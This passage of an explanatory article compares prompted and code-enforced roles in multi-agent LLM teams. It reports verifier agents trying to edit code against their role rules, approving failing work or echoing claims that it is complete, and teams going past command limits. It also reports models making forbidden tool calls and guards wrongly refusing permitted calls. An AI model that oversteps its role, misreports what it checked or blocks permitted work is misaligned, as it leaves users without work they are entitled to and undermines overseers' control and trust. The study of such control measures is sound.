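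The researchers planned 450 runs to compare this arrangement with roles set only by prompts. They used 25 tasks, three model families and two variants of each task, under three conditions. With prompted roles, the agents shared their tools and their message history. With enforced roles, both were separate. The third condition kept the permissions but let the agents share the history. After exclusions, 400 runs were valid, including nearly all those in the first two conditions:

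| | Prompted roles | Enforced roles |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Tasks passed | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Attempts by the verifier to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Planning by the executor | 261 | 416 |
| Average share of turns that broke a role rule | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The pass rates did not differ significantly, and there is no sign that enforcement helped the teams solve more tasks. Enforcement may still have had an effect, since a rough calculation from these numbers is consistent with anywhere from a 13-point drop in the pass rate to a 9-point rise.

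Enforcement changed the verifiers' behaviour in a way that the pass rates don't show. The verifier tried to edit the code 1.7 times per run on average with prompted roles, compared with 0.5 times under enforcement. The overall share of rule-breaking turns hardly changed, however, because the executor did more planning. The enforced executor could no longer read the full requirements or the planner's reasoning, so it had to work out whatever the planner's message left out. In another set of TeamBench runs, only about a fifth of the important details in the planner's messages reappeared in the executor's work, although this measure misses details that the executor used without repeating.

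### Why the verifiers made fewer edits

The permissions may not account for the whole fall from 256 attempts to 72, because the agents in the enforced teams also had separate histories. A verifier that has the executor's whole debugging session in its input may carry on with the work, and it is less likely to do so if it receives a finished script and some test logs.

The third condition should have distinguished between these explanations, but it lost 48 of its 50 Gemini runs when the researchers hit a usage limit for Gemini-3 Flash. That left 102 of 150 runs, in which 8.9% of turns broke a role rule, more than in either of the other conditions. This might mean that permissions do little to keep agents in their roles while they share a history, but the higher rate might equally be due to the missing Gemini runs. Kim and colleagues treat the condition as inconclusive.

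The figures also count events turn by turn, so a verifier that makes ten edits in one run adds ten to the total. With prompted roles, an edit works and the verifier can make another, but with enforced roles, it gets an error and has a good reason to stop. Suppose that 64 verifiers in each condition tried to edit. If they averaged four attempts each where edits worked and 1.125 where edits failed, the totals would be 256 and 72. Permissions would then have reduced repeat attempts without making any verifier less likely to start editing.

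In their planned statistical test, the researchers also found no significant difference in role-keeping between prompted and enforced roles after correcting for running several tests.

It is more certain that the permissions protected the files. The enforced verifiers tried to edit the code 72 times, although the verifier's role prompt, as printed in the paper, states that it cannot modify the workspace. None of those attempts could change the files. This is the main reason to give the reviewer in the sales pipeline read-only access, whatever effect the permissions have on the number of attempts.

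### Approvals of failing work

A read-only reviewer can still approve a bad script. In a larger TeamBench experiment, Kim and colleagues tried every assignment of three models to the three roles and compared the verifiers' verdicts with a grading program's results. The verifiers approved 384 (49.4%) of the 778 submissions that failed the program's checks.

Another 942 runs had no valid verdict because of errors, timeouts or an unfinished verifier turn. The rate falls to 22.3% if all 942 are counted as failing submissions that the verifier rejected, which is the most generous assumption possible. The higher rate is more relevant to a developer who has received an approval and wants to know how reliable the verifier was.

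| Verifier's model | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 77% | 19% |

Some verifiers approved the work without examining the test logs, and others repeated the executor's claim that everything was complete. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better. The permissions may also have contributed, because they prevented the verifiers from running tests themselves. People were no stricter in a small pilot study with the same division of roles. The person acting as verifier approved the work in all 11 three-person teams, although the submissions met only 60% of the program's checks on average.

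In one set of 155 tasks, teams scored 5.5 points higher without a verifier. All the agents in those runs used Gemini-3 Flash, the least reliable verifier in the table, so this is weak evidence against verifiers in general. But in *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) reanalysed other TeamBench runs with six models and found that removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 points.

Heng's reanalysis also shows how a small enforcement detail can make a team look better than it is. Under TeamBench's default grading, teams passed 35.4% of tasks and single agents with full access passed 15.9%. But the default grader fails any run without a signed verdict file, and single agents often didn't write one. When Heng ignored failures caused only by a missing file, the rates were 36.0% and 31.1%, and the difference was no longer significant. Kim and colleagues make the same correction in their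 main ranking and found no significant average advantage for teams on the 155 tasks. Teams did about 16 points better on the 20% of tasks where single agents scored lowest, and worse where single agents did well.

One response to unreliable verifiers is to have models gather the evidence and code decide the verdict. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with six model roles. Models list what the task requires, propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result. An ordinary program then combines the results. If a check fails to complete, the requirement stays unverified, and no model can award a pass. In the sales pipeline, a reviewer's "Looks fine" would have no effect unless a check had, for example, recalculated each month's total from the sales file.

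They tested the system on 36 programming tasks with five attempted solutions each, some correct and some not. It ranked a correct solution first in 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a method in which the same model scored the solutions. The comparison may overstate the new system's advantage, because the system has only a few levels of verdict, which produces ties, and a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied solutions was correct. A model can also make errors at any step it performs, such as overlooking a requirement.

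### A limit on the whole team

Some rules apply to the agents' combined actions, so separate permissions for each agent can't enforce them. Heng tested one such rule with GPT-6 Sol on a TeamBench task that limits the team to 20 commands in total. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, with 57 to 72 commands each. When the software showed the agents a live count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the software refused the 21st command, no team could exceed the limit, though the agents tried up to 32 more times.

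The limit did not visibly harm the teams' work, as their average score on the task was 0.874 with enforcement and 0.860 without it. Dividing the budget in advance, with 14 commands for the executor and 6 for the verifier, also prevented every violation, and the score was 0.960. With only five runs per version and some other differences in the set-up, we can't conclude that fixed shares are better. But they are easy to program and would suit a rule such as "Run the sales script no more than ten times."

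Enforcement can fail without any misbehaviour by the agents. In an earlier version of the experiment, the guard counted entries in the task's spending record, but the rule applied to commands. Teams issued 22 to 67 commands, and the guard made no difference. Developers should therefore test a new guard with an action it ought to block. Otherwise, if the guard never fires, they may not be able to tell whether it is broken or the team is following the rule.

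### Wrong refusals and other costs

Guards can also block work that the rules allow. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) placed coded gates in front of an airline's booking tools and compared every blocked call with the correct solution to the task, counting a block as wrong if the solution included that call.

| What the gate checks | Calls blocked | Wrongly blocked |
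|---|---|---|
| Whether the customer may cancel | 161 | 0 |
| Whether the agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic-economy bookings | 18 | 3 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

About a fifth of all refusals were wrong, and most of those came from the baggage gate. Even so, using four gates, including the baggage gate, raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The improvement came mainly from the cancellation gate, and no one could tell from the overall success rate that the baggage gate was almost always wrong. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, although the researchers did not repeat that test.

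Correct refusals don't guarantee success either. In one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly triggered the same gate and failed all five attempts. The gates also returned a reason for each refusal, so the agent may have benefited from the explanation as well as the block. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have produced some of the gain.

Their gates let a call through if their own code crashes. This avoids needless refusals, but it would be a poor choice for the approval gate in the sales pipeline, where a crash would let unreviewed code run.

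Translating written rules into code introduces errors of its own. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from customer-service policies, then used a program to look for rules that could not work. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. One candidate, taken from an instruction to authenticate the user before any action, blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two authentication tools, so the agent could not have authenticated anyone. The approval rule could fail in the same way if a developer blocked all the tools until the reviewer approved a script, because the reviewer needs a tool to approve it.

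After this check, the gates cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, with a Gemma 4 model as the agent. Compliant calls fell only from 119 to 113, so the gates don't seem to have achieved this by blocking everything. For the shop, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

The drawback was clearer in a set of 16 harmless banking tasks, where the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. The sample is small and the difference could be due to chance, but at least one refusal was plainly unhelpful. The policy allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, so the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

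Yu and colleagues suggest that before switching on a rule, developers replay it over records of successful runs and count how many calls it would have refused. During development, this test exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful runs. The test requires no model calls and would suit most pipelines, but it can't reveal problems in situations that the records don't include.

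Checking each action with a second model avoids some of the translation work, but it is slower. In a version that Yu and colleagues built for comparison, conversations took 74% longer on average, while the coded gate needed only microseconds per decision.

### What the prompt still adds

Stating a rule in the prompt is still worthwhile when code enforces it, because every blocked attempt wastes a turn. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to provoke a forbidden call. Without the policy in its prompt, the model made such a call in over 98% of cases. With the policy, which was a few paragraphs long, it did so in about 15% of cases in one set of tests and 13% in another. A gate would therefore have had far fewer calls to block.

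The remaining violations are too common for an important rule. In the same tests, a second model acting as a guard was not clearly better. Guards based on GPT-6-luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 let through 10% to 17% of the violations, and a specially trained guard let through about 8%.

Some rules can't be fully enforced in code. Read-only access keeps the reviewer from editing the script, but the comment-only rule also forbids posting a rewritten version for the engineer to copy. A program that looks for code in the reviewer's messages can't reliably tell a rewrite from a quotation, and message-revision systems such as ATC still depend on a model's judgement. For this part of the rule, the prompt may be the most practical option.

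Restricting an agent's permissions can also make a clear prompt more important. An engineer without `fetch_url` needs to know what to do when the December figures are missing, and an executor that can't read the full requirements depends on what the planner passes on. The developer can put these instructions in the role prompts and have the software record every blocked attempt. If the engineer keeps trying to `import os`, the developer can see from the record that the sentence about imports needs rewording.
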